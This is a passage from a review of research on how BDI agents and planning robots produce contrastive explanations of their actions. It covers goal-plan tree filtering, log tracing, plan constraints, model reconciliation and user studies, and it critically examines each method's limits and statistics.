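Walking to the kitchen has no valid foil because it is the second step in the kitchen plan, after getting a card. By then the agent has committed to the plan, and nothing else in the tree could replace that step. Yet "Why did you go to the kitchen instead of the shop?" is a natural question, probably more natural than one about the card. The filter would still give a sensible answer if the person named the shop, but the test matters when they don't name an alternative.

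For a question with an unstated foil, the algorithm works out the answer for every valid foil and combines them:

E(X / ?) = the union of E(X / f) over all valid foils f of X

Here E(X / f) is the set of factors that explain why the agent did X instead of f. A factor therefore disappears only if the filter removes it for every valid foil. This rule is cautious because it keeps anything that might matter to the person.

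It can also cancel the benefit of contrast. If someone asks "Why did you get your own card?" without naming an alternative, one of the valid foils is walking to the shop, which brings back all six factors. If they ask "Why did you go to the kitchen?", there are no valid foils, so the union is empty and a working system would have to give the full explanation instead. Such questions are common, since most of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected named no alternative.

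### How much shorter the answers are

To measure how much smaller contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, and each goal had two to five children. He based these settings on the 22-node pancake tree from earlier work by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues. For every action in each tree, a program generated a trace that included the action, then compared the size of the full explanation with that of the contrastive one for each valid foil.

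Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size, so the difference in length grew as the full explanation got longer. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones on two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

The flat median makes sense because a contrastive explanation covers mainly the part of the tree between the fork and the action. A full explanation collects goals and conditions all the way to the top of the tree, along with preconditions from every earlier action, so it grows with the size of the program. The test gave the algorithm one foil at a time, so it doesn't show how long the answers are when the person names no foil. The coffee example suggests that they can be much longer.

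### What people thought of the answers

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people he recruited online. He received 161 responses and discarded 30 from people who failed at least one of two attention checks, for instance by agreeing that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. He removed another 27 from people whose answer to a single question about trust didn't fit their answers to a longer set of questions. This left 104 people in three groups, which saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

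The 27 were a fifth of those who passed the attention checks. Since trust was also one of the outcomes, leaving them out could have affected the results.

All participants read about two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue, with three scenarios for each. At the end, all three groups compared the full and contrastive explanations for every scenario and marked which they preferred.

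| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | What only the full explanation contained | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot took the ingredients from the cupboard. | All the ingredients were at home. | It had not collected everything it needed, and wanted to do so and make pancakes. | Contrastive |
| The robot mixed the ingredients by hand. | It had no mixer. | It wanted to make the mix and the pancakes. | Contrastive |
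| The robot flipped the pancake with a spatula. | It had a spatula. | The first side was ready, and it wanted to cook and make pancakes. | Full |
| The drone moved towards a charging station. | It was not at the station, so it could not charge yet. | Its battery was low, it had no new requests, and it had a goal to support the rescue. | Full |
| The drone gave supplies to a rescuer. | It was with the rescuer and held supplies it had yet to deliver. | Its battery was not low and it had no new requests, plus its task and goal. | No clear preference |
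| The drone moved towards the depot. | It was not holding the supplies and was not at the depot. | The supplies were undelivered, its battery was not low and it had no new requests, plus its task and goal. | No clear preference |

The preferences in the first four scenarios were statistically significant. In the last scenario people split into two camps, so the lack of an overall preference doesn't mean they were indifferent.

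On trust, contrastive explanations did better than full ones. These are the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

The difference between contrastive and full explanations was significant for the robot (p = 0.009) and narrowly so for the drone (p = 0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. One passage in the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but this would not change the order. People's general trust in technology also correlated with their trust in the robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38).

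Most of the other measures showed little difference between the two kinds of explanation. Participants rated them as equally good in all six scenarios, and as equally close to the right level of detail. Those who saw contrastive explanations were more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two scenarios. They also felt they understood the system better, but only in the second scenario (p = 0.041), and one such result across six scenarios could easily be chance.

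In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who saw full explanations were significantly less likely to believe that the system had done what it should than people who saw no explanation. Winikoff describes this as a loss of trust, but ratings of trust itself didn't differ significantly. He suggests that an explanation may do harm if it is too long or complex.

Length alone doesn't seem to explain the results. The full explanations in those two scenarios had only four factors each, while those in the last two had seven and led to no significant drop. The wording may have mattered as well. The full explanation for the charging scenario mentions that the drone had received no new requests, which could confuse someone who has just read that it accepted a request to guide a rescuer. In both delivery scenarios, the full explanation includes a task to guide the rescuer, although the request was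 to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave this out, which may partly explain their advantage in trust.

None of the explanations in the study contained a valuing. This is a serious gap, because Winikoff and Sidorenko had found that people liked valuings more than any other element, and the two-factor answer about the staff card depends on one. The study also involved only systems that behaved sensibly, so it doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice when a system isn't behaving sensibly.

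### The wrong foil

Winikoff suggests that people preferred the full explanation in some scenarios because the contrastive one sometimes assumed a foil that they had never considered. In the spatula scenario, the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Both ways of flipping require the first side to be ready, so the filter removed that factor and left only "I have a spatula". Participants didn't know what the foil was, because the explanation didn't mention it. Anyone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, instead of letting it cook longer, didn't get the one factor that explained it.

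The same reading fits the charging scenario, even though that explanation named its foil. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but then flew towards a charging station. Most people would probably ask why it wasn't guiding the rescuer, and the answer is that its battery was low. The explanation instead compared flying to the station with charging the battery, and left out the low battery because it applied to both.

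The answers in these two scenarios contained only one factor each, a length that Winikoff and Sidorenko had found too short. But people preferred the contrastive answers in the first two scenarios, which also had a single factor. "I do not have a mixer" may work because mixing with a machine is the alternative most people would think of, but the study didn't ask participants what they had expected.

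Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested the choice of foil more directly in a decision-support experiment, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 people to choose exercises for fictional characters, and most of the participants had advice from an AI system. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the system recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, while a contrastive one notes that many people would choose resistance training and explains that pilates does more for flexibility.

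The researchers predicted the foil with a model trained on earlier people's choices, picked it at random, or had participants choose an exercise first and used that. People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more about the task than people who saw one-sided explanations. They also learned more than people who saw random foils, but this difference was only marginally significant. People whose own choices were used as the foil did not differ significantly in learning from those who saw predicted foils, but they felt less competent and less in control.

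This only weakly supports the idea of the wrong foil. A poor foil may do less harm when the explanation names it, because people can then see what the system is comparing. All the contrastive explanations in this experiment named the foil, but four of the six in the BDI study did not. An agent could easily name the foil, since it already needs one to work out the answer.

Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil. This is more reliable than guessing it, as long as the user can describe the alternative in terms that match an action in the program. When a user just asks "why?", the agent could choose one of the valid foils using a model of what the user is likely to expect. This would avoid the long answers that come from combining all the valid foils.

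### The event that ruled out the foil

The owner can learn from a list of factors that there was no beer in the fridge, but not that the robot found this out only when it got there. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan* (2026), look for such discoveries in the agent's log. Their method works on programs in AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents, and treats a plan's trigger and conditions together as its preconditions.

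Their main example is a domestic robot whose owner asks for a beer. The robot believes that there is one in the fridge and goes to get it. When it arrives, it sees that there is none and orders five online. The owner wants to know why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Ex-Plan answers in four steps:

1. It searches the log for the plan that produced the order.
2. It searches the plan library for plans that contain the foil, which is getting a beer. If there are several, it takes the one whose preconditions are most similar to those of the real plan. One possible measure of similarity is the number of preconditions that the two plans share, divided by the number that appear in either.
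3. It lists the preconditions that the foil plan has and the real plan lacks.
4. For each of these, it goes back through the log from the moment the agent selected the real plan, and finds the last event that made the precondition false.

The goal that the owner should have a beer triggers both plans, and both require the robot to be at the fridge. The plan to get a beer also requires a beer to be available there. The log shows that when the robot reached the fridge, it stopped believing that a beer was available. Ex-Plan returns this event, followed by the selection of the ordering plan and the order itself.

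The example also shows why the last step is necessary. Davies and Esfandiari list the availability of beer as the only difference between the two plans, but in their code the plan to get a beer also requires that the robot isn't already holding one, and the ordering plan doesn't. The robot wasn't holding one at the time, so this precondition didn't stop it from getting a beer. Comparing the plans can only identify candidate preconditions, and the log is needed to find which of them failed.

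Davies and Esfandiari work out that the goal-plan tree method would start with four factors in this case and reduce them to one, the lack of available beer. Both methods give this reason, but Ex-Plan also explains when and how it came about. Ex-Plan finds the event in one step, whereas the dialogue that Dennis and Oren proposed might need a long series of questions.

In another example, a cleaning robot cleans the kitchen when someone expected it to clean the dining room. Two preconditions of the foil plan failed: the dining room was no longer next on the list, and it had heavy foot traffic. Ex-Plan finds an event that explains each failure. Only the report of foot traffic is likely to satisfy the person, since the change to the list followed from it.

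The problem is clearer when an autonomous car turns left instead of right. The plan for turning right requires the car to believe that right is its chosen route, so the plan was ruled out when that belief was removed. From this answer, the passenger learns only that the car no longer planned to turn right, not that it changed its route because of a traffic report. Ex-Plan can trace the answer back to the plan that removed the belief and the event that triggered that plan, but only if the log links each change to the plan responsible. Without this tracing, the answer's usefulness depends on which conditions the programmer happened to write into the plan for turning right.

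### When both options were open

Ex-Plan explains why the foil was impossible, so it can explain little when the foil was possible. In the coffee example, the agent could have used a colleague's card. No event ruled that out, so Ex-Plan would return no explanation. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limit and note that the agent would also have to log why it selected one available plan over another.

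The method has other limits:

- It treats the real plan and the foil plan as alternatives at the same decision. It doesn't fully handle a foil from elsewhere in the program, such as going to the shop instead of getting a card.
- Some versions of AgentSpeak let an agent derive beliefs from rules. A derived belief can become false without any entry in the log, so Ex-Plan would miss it.
- The user has to state the foil, and may not know what the program calls it.

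For the evaluation, the researchers asked one question in each of three scripted scenarios, which they ran on their own simplified version of AgentSpeak. No users took part, so there is no evidence yet that people find a logged event more helpful than a list of beliefs. A logged event could well help a developer looking for a fault, but a person at home may only want to know that the fridge was empty.

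*AgentSpeaX* adapts the goal-plan tree method to Jason, a widely used platform for AgentSpeak programs. It adds a time to every factor so that an agent that did something repeatedly can explain one particular occasion. It also handles choices between available plans differently, because Jason checks plans in the order the programmer listed them and uses the first one that applies. Winikoff and colleagues therefore treat these choices like *sone* nodes, and include a valuing only if the program contains separate information about preferences.

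This prevents the agent from reporting a preference that it never had. But if the plan for using its own card came first in the file, the agent would answer the question about the cards only by saying that it had its own card. It would not mention the order of the plans, which determined the choice. In the published example, a cleaning robot is asked why it picked up some rubbish at a particular time. That question has no foil, so the example doesn't test this problem. The researchers also converted the robot's log by hand and did not test the explanations with users.

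## How can a robot justify its plan against the one a person expected?

A BDI agent can look up the plan a person expected in its plan library, but a robot that uses a planner has no such library. To answer "why this plan?", the robot can either work out the expected plan afterwards and compare it with its own, or find and correct the mistaken belief that led the person to expect a different plan.

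### From a question to a constraint

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, take the first approach. They treat the foil as an extra rule that the plan must obey:

1. The person picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the actions it concerns.
2. The program adds the matching constraint to the planning problem.
3. The same planner solves the new problem, and a separate program checks that the result is also a valid plan for the original problem.
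4. The person sees the two plans side by side, with their costs, and can ask another question about either.

Π is the original problem, and φ is a constraint that a plan either satisfies or violates. Any plan that solves the new problem, Π × φ, also solves Π and satisfies φ. The explanation is a comparison of the plan for Π with the plan for Π × φ.

The question types come from a study in which people asked 168 questions about plans. These are the types that the method can handle:

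| Question | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 | A must not appear. |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | A must appear at some point. |
| Why A at this point rather than B? | 35 | Keep the plan up to this point, do B, and plan the rest afresh. |
| Why A before B? | 10 | B must come before A. |
| Why A at this time? (three types) | 14 | A must happen inside a given period, or earlier or later than it did. |

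The planning language has no way to state a rule such as "never do A", so Krarup and colleagues express it through the actions and the goal. To force A into the plan, they make A add a marker recording that it has happened, and they include that marker in the goal. To keep A out, they start with a marker for "A has not happened", make A delete it, and require it at the end. The planner stays the same, which matters to people who already trust it.

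### Three questions for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has to deliver one parcel to Ana and one to Ben. The drive from the depot takes 4 minutes to Ana and 6 to Ben. The drive between Ana and Ben takes 5 minutes by Market Street or 7 through the park. The battery allows 14 minutes of driving, and the job ends at the second delivery.

| Question | Constraints so far | Best plan | Driving time |
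|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | None | Depot, Ana, Market Street, Ben | 9 minutes |
| Why Ana before Ben? | Ben before Ana | Depot, Ben, Market Street, Ana | 11 minutes |
| Then why use Market Street? | Ben before Ana, no Market Street | Depot, Ben, park, Ana | 13 minutes |
| Why not go back to the depot for the second parcel? | Both of these, plus a return to the depot between deliveries | None | Needs 16 minutes |

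The answer to the first question is that going to Ben first would take two minutes longer. The first constraint still applies in the second question, so the person sees the combined effect of both changes. The third question would require a trip to Ben (6 minutes), back to the depot (6) and on to Ana (4), which is more than the battery allows.

If the person had asked the third question about the original plan, the robot could have gone to Ana, back to the depot and on to Ben in exactly 14 minutes. So "It can't be done" is true only under the constraints the person has built up. Krarup and colleagues let people return to any earlier version of the problem, but leave explanations of why a problem has no solution to future work.

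In their own example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, store two pallets in about 20 minutes. Tom prepares a shelf and then drives to another one to clear the way for Jerry, but the reason for this move isn't apparent. If someone asks why Tom moved, the planner has to make a new plan without that move, which takes the robots 23.5 minutes. The screen shows only the two plans, each a list of about a dozen actions, so the person has to work out the reason from them.

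### When the comparison is unfair

Comparing the two plans justifies the original only if the alternative fairly represents what the person had in mind. Using an earlier version of the method, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) asked in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* why Tom drove away from a pallet instead of picking it up. In the new plan, Tom picks up the pallet, puts it straight back down and carries on much as before. This plan obeys the constraint and takes 3.5 minutes longer, but the person presumably wanted Tom to deliver the pallet.

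Krarup and colleagues later wrote a stronger constraint that requires the requested action to contribute to one of the goals. They tried it on a question about why Tom didn't prepare an extra shelf. With the plain constraint, Tom prepared the shelf but nobody used it, and the plan took 23 minutes. With the stronger one, Tom put a pallet on the shelf and picked it up again, and the plan took 29 minutes. This made the shelf part of the delivery, but the detour was still pointless.

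The cause may also be the planner, since many planners don't guarantee the best plan. Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 constrained problems, which they made by adding random questions to problems from planning competitions. The median delay was less than four seconds for each original problem. The planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 in the time allowed, which doesn't prove that no plan exists for them.

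For some of the harder problems, the constraint led to a better plan than the original, and in those cases the answer to the person's question is that their idea was better. A worse plan doesn't prove that the person's idea was worse, because the planner may have missed the best way to carry it out.

### What people ask about plans

Fifteen people watched animations of three plans, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and planes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They asked 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions and 11 were "what" or "how" questions. Six of the why-questions were unrelated to the plan, such as questions about the animation. Krarup and colleagues classed the remaining 151, or 89.9% of all 168 questions, as contrastive.

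The method can encode all 151 questions, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers drew up the question types from these same questions. They also defined "contrastive" broadly, so that "Why did the robot do A?" counts because it implies the alternative of not doing A. Only 35 of the why-questions (22%) named a different action that the person had expected. Wachowiak and colleagues found a similar share, with 28% containing an explicit alternative.

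The two studies differ much more in how often people asked "why?". Why-questions made up 93% of the total here, but less than 10% in the study of household robots. This may be because participants here had read a detailed description of each task, and someone who already knows the rules has less need to ask "what?" or "how?". The instructions are a less likely reason. They limited questions to the plan's decisions for two of the three animations, but 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation, which had no such limit, were why-questions.

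Krarup and colleagues also tested the answers on 20 volunteers, who questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or no longer found it useful. Ten of them saw the differences between the plans in colour, with the costs highlighted. The other ten saw the same pairs of plans without the colour or highlighting. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second.

Both groups saw the alternative plan, so the study tested the highlighting, not the method itself. The reported p-value of about 0.0000001 is too small for the reported t-value (5.57) in a comparison of two groups of ten people. It fits a test that treated every rating as if it came from a different person, which would overstate the certainty of the result. The study also measured satisfaction, not whether people understood the plan.

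Several participants wanted the explanation to give reasons as well as differences. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", and another wanted the answer as a sentence. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) proposes an algorithm that describes in words only the differences between two plans. These descriptions would save people from comparing long lists, but may still not explain why one plan is better.

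### Rules as reasons

Some agents have to follow policies, which are rules about what they may or must do. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses these rules to supply the missing reasons. Its agent incurs a penalty for each policy it breaks and looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. The program also turns a question into a constraint and solves the problem again, but it then lists the policies that the new solution breaks.

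In one example, an agent draws up schedules for nurses. When someone asks why Zelda has 3 February off, the agent generates a new schedule in which she works that day. This schedule breaks the policy that Zelda's first weekly day off should be a Saturday, and the agent gives that as the reason. A delivery robot asked why it didn't go through the park could likewise answer that doing so would break a rule against driving on footpaths.

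The second example is less convincing. When asked why Howard isn't on the day shift on 8 February, the program can't finish its search. It stops after five seconds without a result and uses the latest schedule it has found, in which another nurse, Yanni, loses her preferred shift. According to the explanation, all possible schedules would violate policies, but an unfinished search can't establish that. A note adds that other schedules might violate different policies, but it doesn't mention that one might violate none.

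Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine found each one clear on first reading, but five wanted more information about Howard's shift.

### Correcting the person's picture of the task

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from a question that none of these answers addresses, which is why the person expected a different plan. They argue that people often find a plan strange because their model of the task differs from the robot's. A person may be wrong about the starting situation, the goal, or what an action requires, does or costs. The robot should then correct only as much as the person needs to see that its plan is the best one.

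Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the person's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest in its own model but not in the person's:

C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H)

If π* wouldn't work at all in the person's model, its cost there counts as infinite. A complete explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into a new model M′ in which the robot's plan is the cheapest:

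C(π*, M′) = C*(M′)

Each correction must agree with the robot's own model. The smallest set of corrections that works is called a minimally complete explanation. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes finding an explanation as a search through the pieces of information the robot could give.

Suppose the person in the delivery example believes that the drive from the depot to Ben takes 3 minutes instead of 6. In their model, going to Ben first takes 8 minutes and going to Ana first takes 9, so the robot's plan looks wrong. They also believe that the park route takes 10 minutes when it really takes 7. The robot only has to tell them that the drive to Ben takes 6 minutes. Going to Ben first then takes 11 minutes in their model, which makes the robot's plan the best. The robot doesn't need to correct the error about the park because it makes no difference.

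Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, and whose torso also lowers when it tucks its arm. A person who knows none of this expects Fetch to pick up a block, drive and put it down, and wonders why it tucks its arm first. The smallest explanation is that Fetch can't move unless its arm is tucked.

This explanation can fail later if the person learns that the torso must also be down, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. They will then expect a separate crouching action, and the plan will look wrong again. Fetch can avoid this by explaining at the start that it must crouch to move and that tucking the arm makes it crouch. This takes two corrections instead of one, but the explanation remains valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

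The search can be slow, because in the worst case the program has to try every combination of differences. In one test problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Several explanations may also tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that people don't value them all equally, so size alone is not enough to choose between them.

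### Do people explain plans this way?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to an earlier paper with the same main title, tested the idea in two studies about a search-and-rescue robot. The robot knows which paths rubble has blocked, but its human commander has an old map.

In the first study, 22 students played the robot and marked corrections on the commander's map to justify a route. Those given no limit mostly marked every difference. When asked to give as little information as possible, most gave the smallest explanation that worked. The students were more confident that their corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added comparisons with other routes or their costs, the kind of answer Krarup and colleagues generate.

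In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible or merely workable. They earned points for correct answers and gave up a few for each explanation. After an explanation, they were right in the great majority of cases. The results don't include a comparison with people who judged the same routes without an explanation, so it is hard to say how much the explanations helped.

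People also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map. The theory assumes that such a plan needs no explanation, because the person can find it from their own model. But people are not perfect planners, and they may not have worked out the best plan even with all the right facts.

A robot can also avoid having to explain its plan by doing what the person expects. In this study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. The plans that people would have expected needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. For a delivery robot that makes the same trip every day, the savings from a better plan would soon outweigh the effort of a short explanation.

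### What if the robot doesn't know what the person believes?

One objection to model reconciliation is that a robot can't directly know what a person believes. The 2017 method assumes the robot is given the person's model in the same format as its own, although the paper acknowledges that a real robot would have to learn it. If the robot is wrong about what the person believes, it may correct an error they never made and miss the one that confused them.

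A robot that is unsure what model a person has can look for an explanation that works for every model the person might plausibly have. Krarup and colleagues describe an earlier method by Sreedharan that does this for a set of possible models. The explanation may have to include more information when the robot is more uncertain about the person's model.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict where the person's beliefs and the robot's differ, based on the person's question and the robot's own data. If someone asks why the robot didn't fetch a cup from the table, the question suggests that they can see a cup there, and the robot can check whether it has one on record. The robot therefore doesn't need a full model of the person, which seems more practical in a home, where people won't write down all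 their beliefs for it. But the robot is still guessing what the person believes, so it should let them correct it.

Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the person to work out what they had misunderstood. The two methods compare as follows:

| | Added constraints | Model reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot needs | The foil, in terms that the planner can use | The person's model, or a good guess at it |
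| What the person must be able to do | Ask a useful question and compare two plans | Find the best plan once they have the right facts |
| What the person gets | Another plan and its cost | The facts they lacked or had wrong |
| Main weakness | It may not be clear why the other plan costs more | It has nothing to offer if the person's facts are already right |

In the delivery example, someone who expected the trip to Ben and then Ana to take 8 minutes learns from the first method that it takes 11. They can tell that one of their figures is wrong, but not which. Model reconciliation identifies the wrong figure if the robot knows what the person believed. A robot could reasonably start with the comparison, which requires less knowledge of the person, and look for a mistaken belief if the person is still puzzled.

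### When no plan exists

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies both methods to hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a robot's position or battery charge. The questions it covers include why a plan takes so long and why an action occurs so many times. As in the work of Krarup and colleagues, a program builds the question into the problem and plans again.

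A planner's failure to find a plan is harder to interpret in hybrid systems. A plan may still exist, because no general procedure can decide whether a hybrid problem has a solution. Sarwar therefore uses a separate analysis that can prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists.

He then explains why there is none. One of his methods, a form of model reconciliation, looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of conditions that can't all hold together but could if any one were dropped. In the delivery example, these would be the demand to visit Ben first, the return to the depot and the 14-minute battery. The ban on Market Street is not in the set, because lifting it wouldn't help. This is more useful than "no plan found", because the person learns which demands they could give up.

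Another of his methods finds waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through and identifies which part of the journey is impossible. A person can then see how far the robot could have got.

### After the plan has run

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reviews how robots use causes in explanations. It ranks methods on Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are seeing patterns, predicting the effects of actions, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. It puts the method of Krarup and colleagues on the top rung because the robot has to reconsider its plan with a different action in it.

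The method suits that role only while the planner's model matches what happened. Suppose roadworks made the drive from the depot to Ana take 8 minutes instead of 4, so the whole trip took 13. The question "Why did you go to Ana first?" is about the robot's decision, so the right answer uses the times the robot had when it planned, which were 9 minutes for Ana first and 11 for Ben first.

The question "Would it have been quicker to go to Ben first?" is about what actually happened, and the answer is yes, because that route would have avoided the roadworks and taken 11 minutes instead of 13. If the robot planned again with its old model, it would wrongly answer no. It has to add the delay to its model before replanning, so it needs a record of the trip as well as the plan.

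## When should a robot explain itself, and what should it say?

The methods described so far produce explanations only when someone asks a question. A robot that shares a kitchen with people could also explain itself unprompted, before they wonder whether it has broken down. But people would soon tire of a robot that commented on every movement, so it needs a way to choose the actions worth explaining.

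### Surprise and the wish for an explanation

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 people about a robot that helps with kitchen cleaning. In their main example, the user tells the robot to move the dirty cups from the table into the dishwasher. The user expects the robot to start at the table because it is nearer, but the robot first drives to the dishwasher and opens it.

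Participants read at least three of six scenarios, each with an action the researchers thought people wouldn't expect. The participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). For example, someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation at one level of surprise would have a 77% chance one point higher. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated 120 answers as independent although each person gave several.

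The participants were volunteers from academic institutions, and 70% were aged 25 to 34. They read short descriptions beside a still picture of the kitchen and never saw the robot move. A written description draws attention to an odd action that a busy person at home might not notice. The survey included no routine actions for comparison.

The usefulness ratings differed widely:

| What the explanation contained | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
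|---|---|
| The key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| The key factors and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| A long account of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long account of its intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A single action | 1.53 |

Key contextual factors are the beliefs or conditions behind the robot's current plan, such as the dishwasher being closed. Explanations that gave the high-level goal probably scored so badly because the user had set that goal. Someone who has just asked the robot to put the cups away learns nothing from hearing that this is its goal. Including too much detail did far less harm than leaving out the relevant fact.

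### A table of expected actions

Wang and colleagues turned these results into two algorithms for BDI robots. The one that decides when to explain uses a table, N, that lists the actions the user expects to follow each action *a*. When the robot adopts a plan with the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, it goes through them in pairs:

1. It looks up N(aᵢ), the set of actions that the user expects after aᵢ.
2. If the next action, aᵢ₊₁, is in the set, it needs no explanation.
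3. If not, the robot marks aᵢ₊₁ for explanation and adds it to N(aᵢ).

The robot gives the explanation just before it carries out the marked action. If the table starts empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once. A programmer can avoid this by entering pairs that people already expect, such as opening a door and going through it. Each user can also have their own table. The person who asked for a clean kitchen knows why the robot is going there, but someone else in the house may not.

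The table is a very simple model of what a person expects. It records which action followed which, but not the circumstances. Once the robot has explained why it went to the dishwasher before the cups, it will say nothing the next time, even if it has a different reason. The robot also acts as if the person heard and understood the explanation.

Another gap is that the published procedure never checks a plan's first action, because it only compares actions within the same plan. In a plan to open the dishwasher, the first action could easily be the drive to it. To catch this, the robot would also have to compare the first action with the last action it did under the previous plan.

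### Which facts to mention

The other algorithm decides what to say. A plan to open the dishwasher may be part of a larger plan to store a cup, and both have conditions. Let γ(π) be the conditions of plan π. To explain an action aᵢ, the robot does the following:

1. It collects the conditions of the current plan and all the plans above it into one set, Γᵢ.
2. It goes through the remaining actions of the current plan, starting with aᵢ, until it finds one, aₖ, that changes a condition in Γᵢ.
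3. It returns the conditions and the actions up to that point:

E(aᵢ) = (Γᵢ, (aᵢ, …, aₖ))

In the example, the surprising action is `navigateTo(dishwasher)`, and the relevant condition is `dishwasherDoor(closed)`. Driving to the dishwasher doesn't change this condition, but the next action, `openDoor(dishwasher)`, does. The robot can therefore say that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it. If none of the remaining actions changes a condition, the algorithm returns the rest of the plan, which could be a long explanation.

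The paper's formula includes conditions only from the plans above the current one, but its description also includes those of the current plan. If the closed door is a condition of the plan to open the dishwasher, the formula would leave it out.

The user probably wants to know why the robot didn't fetch the cups first. An explanation that includes the closed door still doesn't fully answer this, because the robot would have to open the door either way. The robot opened the dishwasher first because it can't open it while holding something. One of the explanations in the survey mentioned this, but the algorithm would include it only if a programmer had made it a condition of one of the plans.

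Wang and colleagues built a prototype in Jason but didn't test it on people. The high ratings were for explanations that the researchers wrote for the survey, and the algorithms' own explanations may not do as well.

### Goals or beliefs?

An earlier study by Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (2017), seems to contradict the low rating for goals. It compared explanations that cite a goal with ones that cite a belief. The participants were 19 children and 19 adults at a camp for children with type 1 diabetes. A humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help a fictional child and offered two explanations for each. Participants chose the explanation that better helped them understand the action.

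For example, the robot told Jimmy to take dextrose during a hypo (low blood sugar). The goal explanation was that the robot wanted to teach him to cope with hypos, and the belief explanation was that he didn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar.

*Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) reports that the median child chose the goal 67% of the time and the median adult 78%. Both figures were significantly above half. The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.042) but small, since out of nine choices the median child chose the goal six times and the median adult seven.

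The two studies don't really conflict, because they tested different kinds of goal. Kaptein's robot cited the goal directly above the action, which told people what the action was for, while the explanation in the kitchen survey cited the high-level goal. Kaptein's participants also had to choose between two explanations, so their choices don't show how useful either was. In the hypo example, the two explanations almost imply each other, because a robot would be unlikely to teach Jimmy something he already knew.

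Kaptein suggests that the families preferred goals because they knew a lot about diabetes, since experts had also preferred goals in some earlier work by Harbers and colleagues. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because most adults know how to load a dishwasher and people in the kitchen survey still favoured context. They were less likely to know the robot's situation and limits. A sensible answer would combine the immediate goal with the fact that made the action necessary, for example "I'm opening the dishwasher first because I can't do it with my hands full."

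Another of Kaptein's studies suggests that routine actions may not need an explanation. Children aged 6 to 14 with diabetes used a support system for two and a half to three months. At different times, the system explained its quiz questions, tips and suggested tasks in terms of reasons, in terms of emotions, or not at all. The children followed its suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. This fits the idea that a robot should save explanations for surprises, but the study measured motivation, not surprise or understanding. Hearing why a task was suggested may also give a child a good reason to turn it down.

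Kaptein also had people watch videos of a robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation, and explain the behaviour in their own words. The viewers mentioned emotions in both cases, though slightly less for the robot. But a robot that says it was upset gives an unfaithful explanation unless something in its program corresponds to being upset and affected what it did. Kaptein therefore proposes a way to compute emotions from an agent's beliefs and desires.

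### When the robot fails

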